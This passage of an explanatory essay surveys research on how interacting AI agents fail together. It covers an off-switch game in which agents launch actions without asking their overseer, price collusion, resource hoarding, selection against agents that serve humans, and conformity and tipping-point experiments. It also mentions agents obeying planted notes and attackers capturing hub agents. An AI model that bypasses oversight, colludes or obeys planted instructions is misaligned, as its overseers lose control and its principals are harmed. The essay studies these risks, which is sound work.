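# How interactions among deployed AI agents affect alignment

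## Why the behaviour of groups of AI agents is a separate question

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and acting on its surroundings. It may search the web, write and run code, send email or buy things. The person or organisation it acts for is called its principal. Alignment research studies how to get such systems to do what their developers and principals intend, mostly one system at a time. But agents increasingly deal with other agents. They split up work, negotiate, read what other agents have written and compete for the same goods, and agents that behave well alone may not continue to do so when they interact.

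### What a test of one model leaves out

The usual safety test puts a single model through a set of tasks. A tester writes the instructions, supplies the tools, perhaps plays the part of the user, and scores the result. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, objected that developers build and test their systems in isolation even though those systems will soon interact. Vincent Boulanin, Alexander Blanchard and Diego Lopes da Silva made a similar complaint in an essay for SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Laboratories mostly run their own safety evaluations, they wrote, and no framework requires or even enables them to try their agents out against a rival's. (The Cooperative AI Foundation published the Hammond report and also paid for the SIPRI essay, so these are not two independent witnesses.)

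When one model is tested alone, its surroundings stay as the tester built them. A second agent may refuse the first agent's requests, copy it, undercut it, pass on a mistake, or act differently today because of what the first agent did yesterday. A good score is evidence of how a model behaves in the surroundings where it was tested. A laboratory also can't simply test every combination. If groups can include copies of the same model, twenty models make 210 possible pairs and 42,504 possible groups of five, even for a single task.

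*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) argues that good behaviour by the components of a system does not always produce good behaviour by the whole, so the whole must be assessed as well. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of existing tests, makes the stronger claim that collusion, cascading failures and leaks of information between agents "cannot be predicted from single-agent safety evaluations". As a general rule, that is probably a little too strong, because someone who knows the agents' goals and the payoffs of each choice can predict some group failures by hand. But a single-agent test usually includes neither the other agents nor the payoffs.

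### Terms

An agent is individually aligned if, when tested alone, it does what its developers and principals intend and avoids serious harm. Because this definition depends on who the agent's principal is, a buyer's agent and a seller's agent can both be perfectly aligned and still pursue opposite goals in the same sale.

A safety property composes if a group has it whenever every member has it. For example, if no agent in a group ever sends data outside the company's network, the group never does either. But ten agents that each keep to a spending limit of €1,000 can spend €10,000 between them, so spending limits do not compose. Each property therefore has to be checked separately. When a property does not compose, researchers often speak of collective misalignment. This can mean that the group produces an outcome its principals do not want, or that it produces one its members would not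 have chosen alone, and studies differ over which they measure.

A convention is one of several equally workable ways of acting that agents follow because the others do. For example, driving on the left works as well as driving on the right, as long as everyone on the road does the same. A norm is a shared expectation about how agents should act, backed by approval, reproach or sanction. Someone who breaks a driving convention usually endangers himself as well as everyone else, so the convention needs little enforcement once it exists. Norms tend to need more enforcement because they often forbid actions that would benefit whoever takes them.

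### Who the agents belong to

A company may run dozens of copies of one model on a single job, with an orchestrator assigning parts of the task to subagents. They all work for the same principal. The operator can read every message, test the whole group before relying on it, and switch it off. The typical danger in such a group is that the copies share blind spots, so where one goes wrong, the others are likely to as well, including the one checking the work.

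When agents of different principals meet on shared infrastructure, such as a marketplace, booking system or forum, their interests only partly overlap. The platform's owner can set rules for it but has no say in how other companies train their agents, and each developer knows only its own agent's side of the interaction.

Agents can also interact without anyone having planned it. Suppose one firm's agent leaves working notes in a public code repository, and another firm's agent, busy with an unrelated job, finds the notes and treats them as instructions. No one has written rules for this interaction, and quite possibly no one has a log that shows both sides of it. This kind of case is the hardest to study and to test in advance, because a developer would have to think of it first.

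### A taxonomy of failures

Hammond and colleagues sort failures into three types, based on whether we want the agents to cooperate and whether the agents' goals are identical, partly different or opposed. Their classification is the one most often used as a starting point.

Miscoordination is failure to cooperate despite a shared goal. Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American driving rules and another on Indian ones, so one learned to make way for emergency vehicles by moving right and the other by moving left. Together they failed to clear the road in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. The models were versions of GPT-3.5, which has long been superseded, and the experimenters deliberately gave them conflicting rules, so the result shows how miscoordination can happen but not how often it does.

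Conflict is a failure to cooperate that happens because agents have different goals. For example, an assistant could book a table at every restaurant in town within minutes so that its user could decide later where to eat. If many assistants did this, all the tables would be reserved but many would go unused.

Collusion is cooperation between agents that should not cooperate. For example, pricing agents at rival petrol stations might each learn that undercutting the others does not stay profitable for long, and so keep prices high without exchanging any messages.

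These failures may change in different ways as agents become more capable. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decline as agents get better at communicating and at predicting one another. They do not expect the same of conflict and collusion, because those problems come from the agents' goals, and more capable agents may do more harm in pursuing those goals.

They then list seven risk factors, conditions that make any of these failures likelier:

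- Information asymmetries: one agent knows something that another needs, and cannot or will not pass it on.
- Network effects: a small change in one agent, or in who is connected to whom, can change the behaviour of the whole network.
- Selection pressures: training, and the choices of people who deploy and use agents, can favour traits such as aggression or deceit if those traits win.
- Destabilising dynamics: agents that adapt to one another can set off feedback loops, as trading algorithms did in the American stock market's "flash crash" of 2010.
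- Commitment and trust: agents that cannot bind themselves to a promise miss out on mutual gains, while agents that can bind themselves can also make credible threats.
- Emergent agency: a collection of harmless systems may acquire abilities or goals that none of them has.
- Multi-agent security: networks of agents open up new kinds of attack, such as a malicious instruction that one agent passes on to the next.

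The February 2025 report supports this taxonomy with thirteen case studies: three historical examples, seven drawn from other people's research, and three small experiments of its own. Emergent agency has no case study of its own. *New Report*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's accompanying announcement, acknowledged that most of these dynamics had not yet emerged, so the taxonomy is best read as a list of possible problems to investigate. It also deliberately omits nearly all the benefits that groups of agents might bring, so it is not a basis for judging whether such groups do more harm than good.

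### Two loyal agents and a bad result

The prisoner's dilemma, a standard example in game theory, is the simplest demonstration that individual alignment does not guarantee a good outcome. Take two haulage firms, A and B, whose agents book unloading slots at the same warehouse every morning. Each agent can book only the slots its firm needs, or it can hoard by booking extra slots and cancelling the unwanted ones at the last minute. Suppose the firms' daily gains, in euros, are as follows, with A's gain first in each cell.

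| | B's agent books what it needs | B's agent hoards |
|---|---|---|
| A's agent books what it needs | 300, 300 | 0, 500 |
| A's agent hoards | 500, 0 | 100, 100 |

If B's agent shows restraint, A earns €500 by hoarding and €300 by showing restraint. If B's agent hoards, A earns €100 by hoarding and nothing by showing restraint. Hoarding is better for A either way, and the same reasoning applies to B. So both agents hoard, slots stand empty, and each firm gets €100 when each could have had €300. Hammond and colleagues call this conflict, a term they use for any outcome that falls short of the Pareto frontier, where no party can gain without another losing.

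Neither agent has disobeyed, lied or misunderstood. Either one would have passed a test of the booking task with a fixed calendar, because it would have got good slots for its firm. The firms also cannot fix this by aligning their agents more closely with their own wishes, because if A alone forbids hoarding, A's gain drops from €100 to nothing.

Changing the situation can fix this. Suppose that after each morning there is a probability *p* that the agents meet again the next morning, and that each agent shows restraint until the other hoards, then hoards for good. Restraint earns an expected €300/(1 − *p*). Hoarding earns €500 today and €100 on every later morning, for an expected total of €500 + €100*p*/(1 − *p*). Restraint earns at least as much when *p* is one half or more. This only works if each agent can tell what the other did and deals with the same counterpart every day. Alternatively,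 the warehouse could charge for late cancellations. If hoarding incurred a charge of more than €200 a day, restraint would be the better choice whatever the other agent did.

If the two agents are copies of one model and are certain to choose alike, they can only end up with 300 each or 100 each. Some decision theorists argue that an agent that knows this should show restraint. Others reply that one agent's choice does not cause the other's, so the original argument for hoarding still holds. Finding out which way a real model reasons requires a test that includes a second agent.

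The numbers in this example are invented. The example proves that loyal agents can produce a result that all their principals dislike, but it does not show how often deployed agents face such a game.

### How many agents are out there

By late 2026 personal agents had become a mass product. Meta launched Muse on 8 September, and its *Introducing Muse* (2026) presents Muse as a personal agent that proactively helps people meet their goals. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set one up by 21 October. A quarter of them used it daily, most commonly for shopping, with an average purchase of over $200. As with most products, the number of accounts overstates activity. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cites internal data showing that, a few weeks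 after the launch, a little over 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week.

OpenAI's equivalent is Dots, which can browse, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that on 2 December the company extended Dots from its $100-a-month subscribers to those paying $20. According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, Dots are now on by default for large organisations. The distinction between copies and strangers is unclear for both products. All Muse agents come from Meta, but each works for a different person, so millions of principals with separate interests may be relying on agents that behave in much the same way.

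The wide use of AI agents does not show how much they interact with one another, and public figures on web traffic don't measure this either. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) reports that more than half the traffic reaching sites on the company's network is now automated, with AI agents the fastest-growing part. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for millions of websites, put the share of page requests from bots at 57.5% in June. But Fortune (2026) explained that there is no standard way to measure such traffic and that no provider sees the whole web. Rynne Whitnah, a technical lead at IBM, added that much of it is probably web scraping and search indexing, which long predate agents. More importantly, these figures count visits to websites, so they include an agent that orders shoes from an ordinary online shop without dealing with any other agent.

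That may change soon. Osmonbekov reported that Meta is working with Shopify, Walmart and others on a Personal Agent Protocol, a standard for how consumers' agents would deal with businesses' agents, and that Meta's finance chief expects agents to stop navigating websites as people do. The standard was still under development as of October. Even a perfect count of messages between agents would miss some of the ways they affect each other. The two agents at the warehouse exchanged no messages but affected each other through the booking calendar.

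### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Theory can settle whether a failure is possible. One valid counterexample refutes the claim that a property of individual agents always carries over to the group, and a proof can show under which conditions it does. But neither can establish whether deployed agents meet those conditions.

Controlled experiments can establish causes. The most useful design runs the same agents on the same task alone and then together, so that any difference must come from the interaction. Many experiments don't test the agents alone, which makes it hard to tell whether a behaviour comes from the group or the model. Even a clear result applies mainly to the models and toy setting the researchers chose.

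Observing agents in the open avoids the artificiality of a toy setting, but nobody assigns those agents to groups at random, and people may be steering the ones that seem most independent. Incident investigations, such as those that followed the episode involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, can reconstruct from logs who did what and in which order. They prove that something can happen outside a laboratory, but they can't show how often it happens, because they only cover cases where something went wrong.

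Trials of rules, sanctions and institutions are more practical. They test whether a change like the warehouse's cancellation charge alters what a group does. A rule can pass such a trial before anyone fully understands the failure it prevents, but the trial has to deliberately test whether the rule still works when agents have a strong reason to get around it.

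## Theory: when well-behaved agents make a badly behaved group

The hauliers' agents hoard unloading slots because their firms are rivals, but a group can also fail without rivalry. Agents that share one overseer and one goal can still give each other reasons not to ask permission. Over a longer period, agents that serve people well may lose out to agents that don't. Agents may also have learned to behave well only where someone is likely to notice. Each of these arguments comes from a separate theoretical paper and depends on at least one premise that could be false.

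### Agents that accept correction alone but not together

An agent is corrigible if it lets people oversee it, correct it and switch it off. The standard model of why an agent might do so is the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell published in 2017. In the game, an agent is considering an action, such as launching an advertising campaign, but is unsure how valuable it would be to the person in charge. The agent can act at once, wait for permission, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. If it waits, the person, who knows the action's true value, approves or refuses. If the person never makes mistakes, waiting filters out the harmful cases, so an agent that wants what the person wants does at least as well by waiting as by acting.

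The model has a parameter β for how error-prone the person is. The person approves an action of value *u* with probability e^(*u*/β)/(e^(*u*/β) + 1). With β = 1, an action worth 1 gets approval 73% of the time, and an action worth −1 still gets it 27% of the time. The agent must weigh what the person knows against the risk of a wrong verdict. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) calculated when the agent waits for that verdict, if its belief about *u* follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. It waits as long as μ lies between −σ²/(2β) and σ²/(2β). It acts without asking if μ is above that range, and switches itself off if μ is below it. The range narrows as the agent becomes more certain about *u*, so a sufficiently confident agent stops deferring.

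They then added a second agent. An agent is individually corrigible if, with the other agent switched off, it does at least as well by waiting as by acting or switching itself off. The definition for groups uses the Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. They consider only equilibria in which agents don't randomise. A group is corrigible if everyone waiting is such an equilibrium and if, in every equilibrium, each agent does at least as well by waiting as by doing anything else. This standard is demanding because a single bad equilibrium makes the group incorrigible, even if a good one also exists.

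Their main example has one firm, two advertising campaigns and one marketing manager. Each agent controls one campaign and can launch it, ask the manager, or scrap it. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40/60, so their joint value is 0.4*u*₁ + 0.6*u*₂. Both agents want what is best for the firm. But each expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, with σ = 1 and β = 1. The table lists each agent's expected payoff, with agent 1's first.

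| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 scraps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 scraps | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If the other campaign is not an option, each agent expects 0.49 from asking first and 0.48 from launching, so it prefers to ask. When both campaigns are possible and agent 2 asks first, agent 1 expects 0.41 from launching and 0.39 from asking. Once agent 1 launches, agent 2 expects 0.10 from launching and 0.03 from asking. In the only equilibrium, both launch without asking. Each agent does so because a manager who gets to choose might run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money. Launching its own campaign ensures that the other gets at most part of the budget.

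The failure occurs over a wider range of values than this example suggests, with its tiny margins and both agents just under the limit of 0.5 at which they would stop asking even when alone. By the paper's formulas, both agents launching is an equilibrium whenever each expects more than 0.3 from its own campaign and an equally large loss from the other's. Between 0.3 and 0.5, the agents are therefore corrigible alone but not together. A more reliable manager raises both limits in proportion, so a gap remains for any manager who sometimes errs.

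The agents don't have to disagree for this to happen. Suppose two actions together are worth the sum of their separate values plus a bonus of 0.15. An agent that expects 0.4 from its own action is under the limit when alone, so it asks permission. If the other agent is going to act, the first agent's action adds an expected 0.55, which is over the limit, so it acts too. Two copies of one model with identical beliefs could end up in this position.

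Individual corrigibility is guaranteed to compose, for any number of agents, only if the value of the actions together is exactly the sum of their separate values. The other agents' actions then add the same amount to each of an agent's options, so they cannot change which option is best. Agrawal and colleagues call this result "knife-edge" because even a slight departure from additivity removes the guarantee. Agents that are unsure enough can still remain corrigible under small departures. For example, an agent that expects 0.2 from its action would still ask permission with a bonus of 0.15.

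The weakest point of the argument is its account of why agents defer. In the model, they defer only because they expect to benefit, which is a shaky basis for corrigibility even with one agent. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* analyzes cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a framework in which an agent learns a person's goals by interacting with them. It finds that the agent can become incorrigible after small changes to the assumptions that the game is played once, that the human is rational and that giving feedback carries no penalty. *The Veto Variable* (2026) repeats a further condition noted by the inventors of the off-switch game, that the agent has no other source for the information it gets by deferring. An agent that has one might prefer to disable its off switch, learn what it needs and only then decide.

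An agent could also defer because it ranks deference strictly above reward for the task, as Nayebi proposes in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, so that no expected gain from the task can outweigh deference. Such an agent would not want to launch early to forestall the manager's choice. The proof about groups doesn't show whether developers can train agents to have that ranking.

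The other assumptions are one overseer, simultaneous choices, fixed beliefs and no communication. Communication could well help. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues described two nations whose cyber-defence agents each get a payoff of 6 if both wait for approval and 3 if both act. If one acts while the other waits, the one that acts gets 4 and the other gets 2. Both waiting and both acting are equilibria, and acting has the higher expected payoff only if an agent puts the chance of the other acting above two thirds. A credible message could lower that estimate, but a dishonest agent could exploit another that believed its message. There is little other theory. The paper identifies only one earlier multi-agent treatment, *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025), which models agents that can always ask a human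 for supervision, including a defending agent that faces an adversary.

### Selection against agents that serve people

*Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) studies a population that changes because agents with more resources multiply, whereas the off-switch game keeps the same agents throughout. Each agent farms either barley or hops and needs a partner with the other crop to brew beer. It then decides how much of its beer to give to humans and how much to invest in expansion. Some farms die in every round, and existing agents receive the replacements in proportion to what they invested. A new farm inherits its owner's principles, so an agent that gives more beer to humans has fewer descendants that share its principles.

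Chassang first looks for principles that are evolutionarily stable. A population is evolutionarily stable if it returns to its original make-up after a few agents of any other type enter it. A population of simple altruists, which give to humans and trade with everyone, is not stable, because a selfish newcomer trades just as much, invests more and spreads. The proposed remedy is to exclude selfish agents from trade.

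A simplified example with invented numbers shows how exclusion works. Suppose agents meet at random, trade with a willing partner yields 10, and serving humans reduces an aligned agent's payoff by 2 per round. Without exclusion, aligned agents earn 8 and unaligned agents earn 10, whatever share of the population is aligned. Now suppose aligned agents refuse to trade with unaligned ones. If a share *a* of the population is aligned, an aligned agent finds a willing partner with probability *a* and earns 10*a* − 2 on average. An unaligned agent can trade only with other unaligned agents and earns 10(1 − *a*) on average.

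| Aligned share of population | Aligned agent earns | Unaligned agent earns |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 1 |
| 60% | 4 | 4 |
| 30% | 1 | 7 |

Above 60%, the aligned agents earn more and spread, and below that their share shrinks. In this example they give up the 2 even when they find no partner. Chassang's agents instead give away a share *s* of what they produce, so the tipping point is 1/(2 − *s*), or about 56% if they give a fifth and 67% if they give half.

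The exclusion works only if agents keep enforcing it, and simple versions fail to ensure this. Suppose every agent gives to humans and refuses to trade with agents that don't. Nobody checks whether a partner enforces that refusal, so an agent that stops enforcing it loses nothing, and it gains extra trades once a few selfish agents appear. A second rule, against trading with lax enforcers, has the same problem because nobody checks whether agents enforce that rule either. Chassang proves that any finite set of such rules fails in this way. A recursive rule survives. Its followers refuse any partner that is less strict than they are in any respect, including in following this rule. A newcomer that drops any of the requirements is therefore excluded.

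But evolutionary stability only requires that a population recover from one small intrusion. Real populations are finite and constantly changing, so a run of bad luck can push them past the tipping point. If aligned agents give away a fifth, an aligned population collapses once selfish agents make up 44% of it, while aligned agents have to make up 56% of a selfish population before they take over. This difference compounds over time. With 20 farms and very rare mutations, Chassang's formula implies that the population is fully aligned only about 1.4% of the time, and this share falls towards zero as the population grows.

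Chassang's answer is "pragmatic" enforcement. Pragmatic agents give to humans and exclude others only while they hold a large majority. When they are outnumbered, they trade with everyone and give nothing. In the two-type version of the model, with suitable thresholds and rare mutations, the whole population is pragmatic at least half the time. The drawback is that aligned agents stop serving people when the agents are outnumbered, and most people would want an aligned agent to keep serving them even then.

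Chassang also ran the economy with language models. In each run, 100 farms, all controlled by OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, played 100 rounds. Each starting set of principles was tested in ten runs. Each set was a short list in plain English, and its first principle was to give humans at least half of the beer.

| Starting principles | Share of beer given to humans | Beer given to humans | Beer produced | Trades completed |
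|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give, trade with anyone | 14% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
| Give, refuse partners who don't | 22% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
| The same, with the recursive rule | 27% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |
| Pragmatic version | 33% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 77% |

The ranking matches the theory's prediction, but generosity declined in every version. Under the first three sets of principles, humans' share had fallen to about 6% in the last twenty rounds. The recursive rule also destroyed so much trade that humans got hardly more beer than under simple exclusion.

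Some of the decline comes from the simulation's design. To save money, Chassang replaced 40% of the farms in every round and gave each farm a one-in-four chance of having one of its ten slots for principles rewritten from scratch. Over 100 rounds, any given principle in a line of descent had roughly a nine-in-ten chance of being overwritten. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the order of the four rows than for how fast real agents would drift.

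The remedy needs two conditions that may not hold. First, production has to stay decentralised, because exclusion hurts only agents that need outside partners. A company whose own fleet grew both crops and brewed the beer could ignore a boycott. Chassang thinks a market with only a few model providers could still meet this condition, since agents built on one model can follow different principles. Second, agents have to be able to see one another's principles. In the simplified example, if unaligned agents pass as aligned half of the time, the tipping point rises from 60% to 70%. If they succeed 80% of the time or more, exclusion doesn't work even when almost all agents are aligned.

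The premise I would expect most people to reject is that serving humans puts an agent at a disadvantage. -->

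## Experiments on conventions and conformity

In the off-switch game and in Chassang's farming economy, agents stop doing what people want because they gain by stopping. A group can also change its members' behavior when no one gains from behaving badly. In the experiments below, agents either earn points for matching a partner or only read which side the other agents are on. This is enough to give some groups preferences that their members did not have alone, and to keep some groups in a position they would not normally choose.

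### The naming game

Researchers have long used the naming game to study how people or simple programs come to share a word without a leader or a vote. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, had language models play it. The game runs as follows:

1. A program picks two agents at random from a group, usually of 24.
2. Each agent sees the same ten letters in a freshly shuffled order and picks one without knowing its partner's choice.
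3. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If they differ, both lose 50.
4. Each agent's next prompt lists its last five meetings, with both choices and the points from each.
5. The program picks another two agents at random, and so on.

The agents earn points only for agreeing with one partner. The prompt describes a 100-round game with a single "Player 2" and never mentions a group, so the agents are not told to reach group-wide agreement.

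Groups of agents still formed conventions with all four models tested, which were three generations of Meta's Llama and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Several letters were about equally popular at first, and then one quickly took over. With every model except Llama 2, the oldest, groups had a convention by the fifteenth round, where a round is longer for larger groups. Groups of 200 agents also converged, as did groups that could choose from the whole alphabet.

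### A bias that no single agent has

Over many runs, some letters won far more often than others, although any letter would have served equally well. Ashery and colleagues looked for the reason in a simpler version that offered only Q and M. The table shows how often agents with no history chose M and how many groups settled on M. Its last two columns show how many committed agents, which always play the rival letter, were needed to overturn an established convention.

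| Model | Agents without history choosing M | Groups settling on M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 49% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 51% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

Testing one Llama agent at the start of a game would reveal no meaningful preference, yet nearly all the Llama groups chose M. The evidence for Claude is weaker, because a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time.

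The bias comes from how agents react to their histories. A Llama 3.1 agent that matched its first partner repeats its letter 99% of the time, and one that failed to match switches 97% of the time. Neither letter has an advantage until agents have failed twice. An agent that failed with M and then Q returns to M 85% of the time, but one that failed with Q and then M returns to Q only 45% of the time. These rates would be equal if agents treated the letters alike. Across the most likely histories, agents choose M 56% of the time on their third turn. Because more agents play M, more of the successful matches are on M, and agents repeat the letter that worked.

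A bias toward one option can appear even without the training that turns a text predictor into an obedient assistant. Ashery and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 without that training, using two random strings. The model initially had no preference between them but favored one by the second meeting.

The classical naming game has no such bias, because its simple agents treat all words alike. It is only a rough guide to language models in other ways too. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) reports that, in a variant where the listener accepts or rejects a proposed word, language models sometimes reject a word they already know, and sometimes drop all the words they know in favour of one they have never seen.

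### Overturning a convention

For the last two columns of the table, the experimenters started with a group in which every agent remembered only successful matches on one letter. They then added committed agents that always played the other letter. The whole group switched to that letter if the number of committed agents exceeded a threshold, called the group's tipping point. Fewer committed agents only caused mismatches.

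Claude's tipping point was 5 of 24, or 21%, in both directions, close to the 25% that Centola and colleagues found in a similar experiment with people in 2018. The other models' results depended heavily on which letter the group already used. A Llama 3.1 group gave up Q without any committed agents, but needed 10 of 24 to give up M. Llama 2 needed 16 of 24, a two-thirds majority, to give up M. The Llama 3 row is not quite comparable with the others, because those agents remembered only three meetings and the experimenters ran only three trials.

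The number of committed AI agents needed to change a group's convention therefore depends on the model and on whether those agents push with or against the group's bias.

### Did the models just remember the answer?

*Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) argued that these conventions may not have emerged from interaction. Papers about coordination games are probably in the training data, so a model might recognise the game and reproduce the known result. Barrie and Törnberg showed the game's rules to 14 models, ten times each. Most identified it as a coordination game and identified repeating a successful choice as the best move, and many predicted that all players would settle on the same choice. Barrie and Törnberg also objected that the simulation code keeps only the last matched word after a success, so the code itself makes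 further matches on that word likely.

The original team, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), responded in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*. They asked their models whether the game was against one player or a whole population, and the models always answered one player. An agent that followed the textbook advice for two players would stick to its first successful letter, and a group of such agents would remain divided because different pairs succeed with different letters. The team also pointed out that a model following a memorised script would have no reason to abandon an established convention when a few committed agents arrive.

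I find the reply convincing on group bias and tipping points, since no textbook could contain those results for a particular model and pair of letters. It is less convincing on whether conventions form in the first place, because a model trained on text about coordination games probably does coordinate more easily. This may not matter much for safety, since deployed agents will have been trained on the same papers. But it makes it risky to assume that agents would coordinate as readily in a situation nobody has written about.

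*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, August 2026) reports an independent test that ran the game on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Ten formed conventions, and Bin Tareaf tried committed minorities of 10% to 40% in nine of those. Two models tipped at 20%, two at 30% and three at 40%, while two never tipped.

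He also found that much of the speed in his main runs came from showing every agent the names in the same order. When he gave each agent its own order, seven of the eight models he retested still converged every time, but they took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. Even then they were faster than the classical simulation, which suggests that copies of a model are also biased toward the same names.

Small changes in prompting could matter as much as the choice of model. Phi-3 formed conventions in 90% of runs when the agent's character was described in a sentence, and in none when the same description was in a table. Llama 3.1 8B always formed a convention when it was prompted to be self-interested, and never did otherwise. So if a model forms no conventions in one set-up, that is only weak evidence that it will not form them in another.

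### Group size can reverse a preference

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) varied the group size in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, whereas most experiments compare a single agent with a group of one fixed size. They kept the payoffs and the memory of five meetings but offered agents only two words at a time, from 11 pairs such as "her" and "his" or "tall" and "short". They used GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, a Qwen model.

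Calling a language model for every move in a group of thousands would cost too much. With two words and a memory of five meetings, an agent has only 1,365 possible histories, so the experimenters recorded each model's probability of choosing each word after every history. Simulated agents then drew their choices from these probabilities. In smaller groups, this method gave nearly the same results as running the models directly.

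Interaction amplified some individual preferences, so that a slight preference for a word became a near-certain group choice. It created preferences where single agents were neutral, and it reversed others, so that the group settled on the word its members initially favored less. Models with almost identical individual tendencies also settled on different words in groups. Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her", while GPT and Llama groups settled on "his".

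Larger groups were more predictable. GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 60% of runs with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with a hundred and all runs with a thousand. A few lucky early matches decide the result in a small group, but in a large group that luck averages out and a small bias in how agents react to their histories decides it. Similarly, a coin that lands heads 51% of the time wins a best-of-three contest only slightly more than half the time, but wins a best-of-10,001 about 98% of the time.

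The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A single Llama agent choosing between "straight" and "gay" leaned towards "straight", but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay". A developer who tested only groups of five or fewer would have missed this reversal. A few cases never settled, such as large groups of Llama agents choosing between "old" and "young".

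Flint and colleagues call a gap between individual and group preferences "collective misalignment", but explicitly distinguish it from misalignment with human values. The words were only labels in a matching game, so a group that settles on "his" has not expressed a view about men. The result shows that testing agents for bias individually can fail to predict even the direction of a group's bias.

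Whether the naming game produces norms depends on how norms are defined. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) counts a pattern as a norm only if, among other things, it could have turned out differently, and notes that the game's result can meet this condition in small groups but not in large ones. If norms must also be backed by approval, reproach or sanction, the game produces none in groups of any size, because both partners lose 50 points for a mismatch and neither can penalise the other for causing it.

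### Who meets whom

In all these games, any agent could meet any other. Deployed agents mostly deal with a few regular contacts, and some have many more contacts than others. Live experiments on such networks have been small. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026), for example, used 16 agents with three neighbours each. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) simulated networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents, using the probabilities recorded in Flint's study.

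The network connecting the agents usually affected how fast a group agreed and rarely what it agreed on, but there were exceptions. When any GPT-4o agent could meet any other, groups of more than 1,000 always settled on "she" over "he". When each agent had just four fixed neighbours, they settled on "he" in 95% of runs with 10,000 agents and in every run with 100,000.

Tipping points changed much more. In the most uneven network, about half the agents had four or five connections and a few hubs had dozens. The median tipping point was 16% when the committed agents were placed at random, 35% when they held the least connected positions, and 3% when they held the hubs. For most models, networks were also easier to tip than groups in which all agents could meet. An operator who measured a tipping point in a test group where all agents can meet could therefore overestimate how safe a real system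 is. An attacker might need only a few well-connected agents rather than hundreds.

These network results come from simulations with older models, so the specific percentages may well not carry over to newer ones. The advantage of the hubs is more likely to carry over, because it held in every condition that Passaro and colleagues tested. The same research group conducted all the naming-game studies described here except Bin Tareaf's and the two on word rejection and small networks.

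### Following the majority

The naming game rewards agents for agreeing, but conformity, an agent's tendency to adopt the position it sees most others holding, doesn't require a reward. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) gave groups of 50 agents a choice between two opinions and offered no reward for agreement. They used nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. Most pairs were political, such as "gun control" and "gun rights", but six were matters of taste, such as "pizza" and "pasta".

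At each step the program picks one agent at random, shows it a shuffled list of the other 49 agents and the opinion each one supports, and prompts it to choose which opinion to support. The agent has no memory of earlier steps, and the prompt does not include its previous opinion.

The group's lean, *m*, is the number of agents supporting opinion A minus the number supporting B, divided by the size of the group. It runs from −1, when all support B, to 1, when all support A. For almost every model and pair, the probability that an agent picks A fits one formula:

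P(*m*) = ½{tanh[β(*m* + *h*)] + 1}

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The parameter β measures conformity. At β = 0 the agent is equally likely to choose either option, and the larger β is, the more closely it follows the majority. The parameter *h* measures bias, and is positive if the agent favours A. Physicists use the same formula for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the other atoms and with an outside magnetic field.

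With β = 2 and *h* = 0.1, agents slightly favour A. The table compares the share of agents that support A with the probability that the next agent picks A.

| Agents supporting A | Share supporting A | Lean *m* | Probability that the next agent picks A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 of 50 | 90% | 0.8 | 97% |
| 35 of 50 | 70% | 0.4 | 88% |
| 25 of 50 | 50% | 0 | 60% |
| 20 of 50 | 40% | −0.2 | 40% |
| 15 of 50 | 30% | −0.4 | 23% |
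| 5 of 50 | 10% | −0.8 | 6% |

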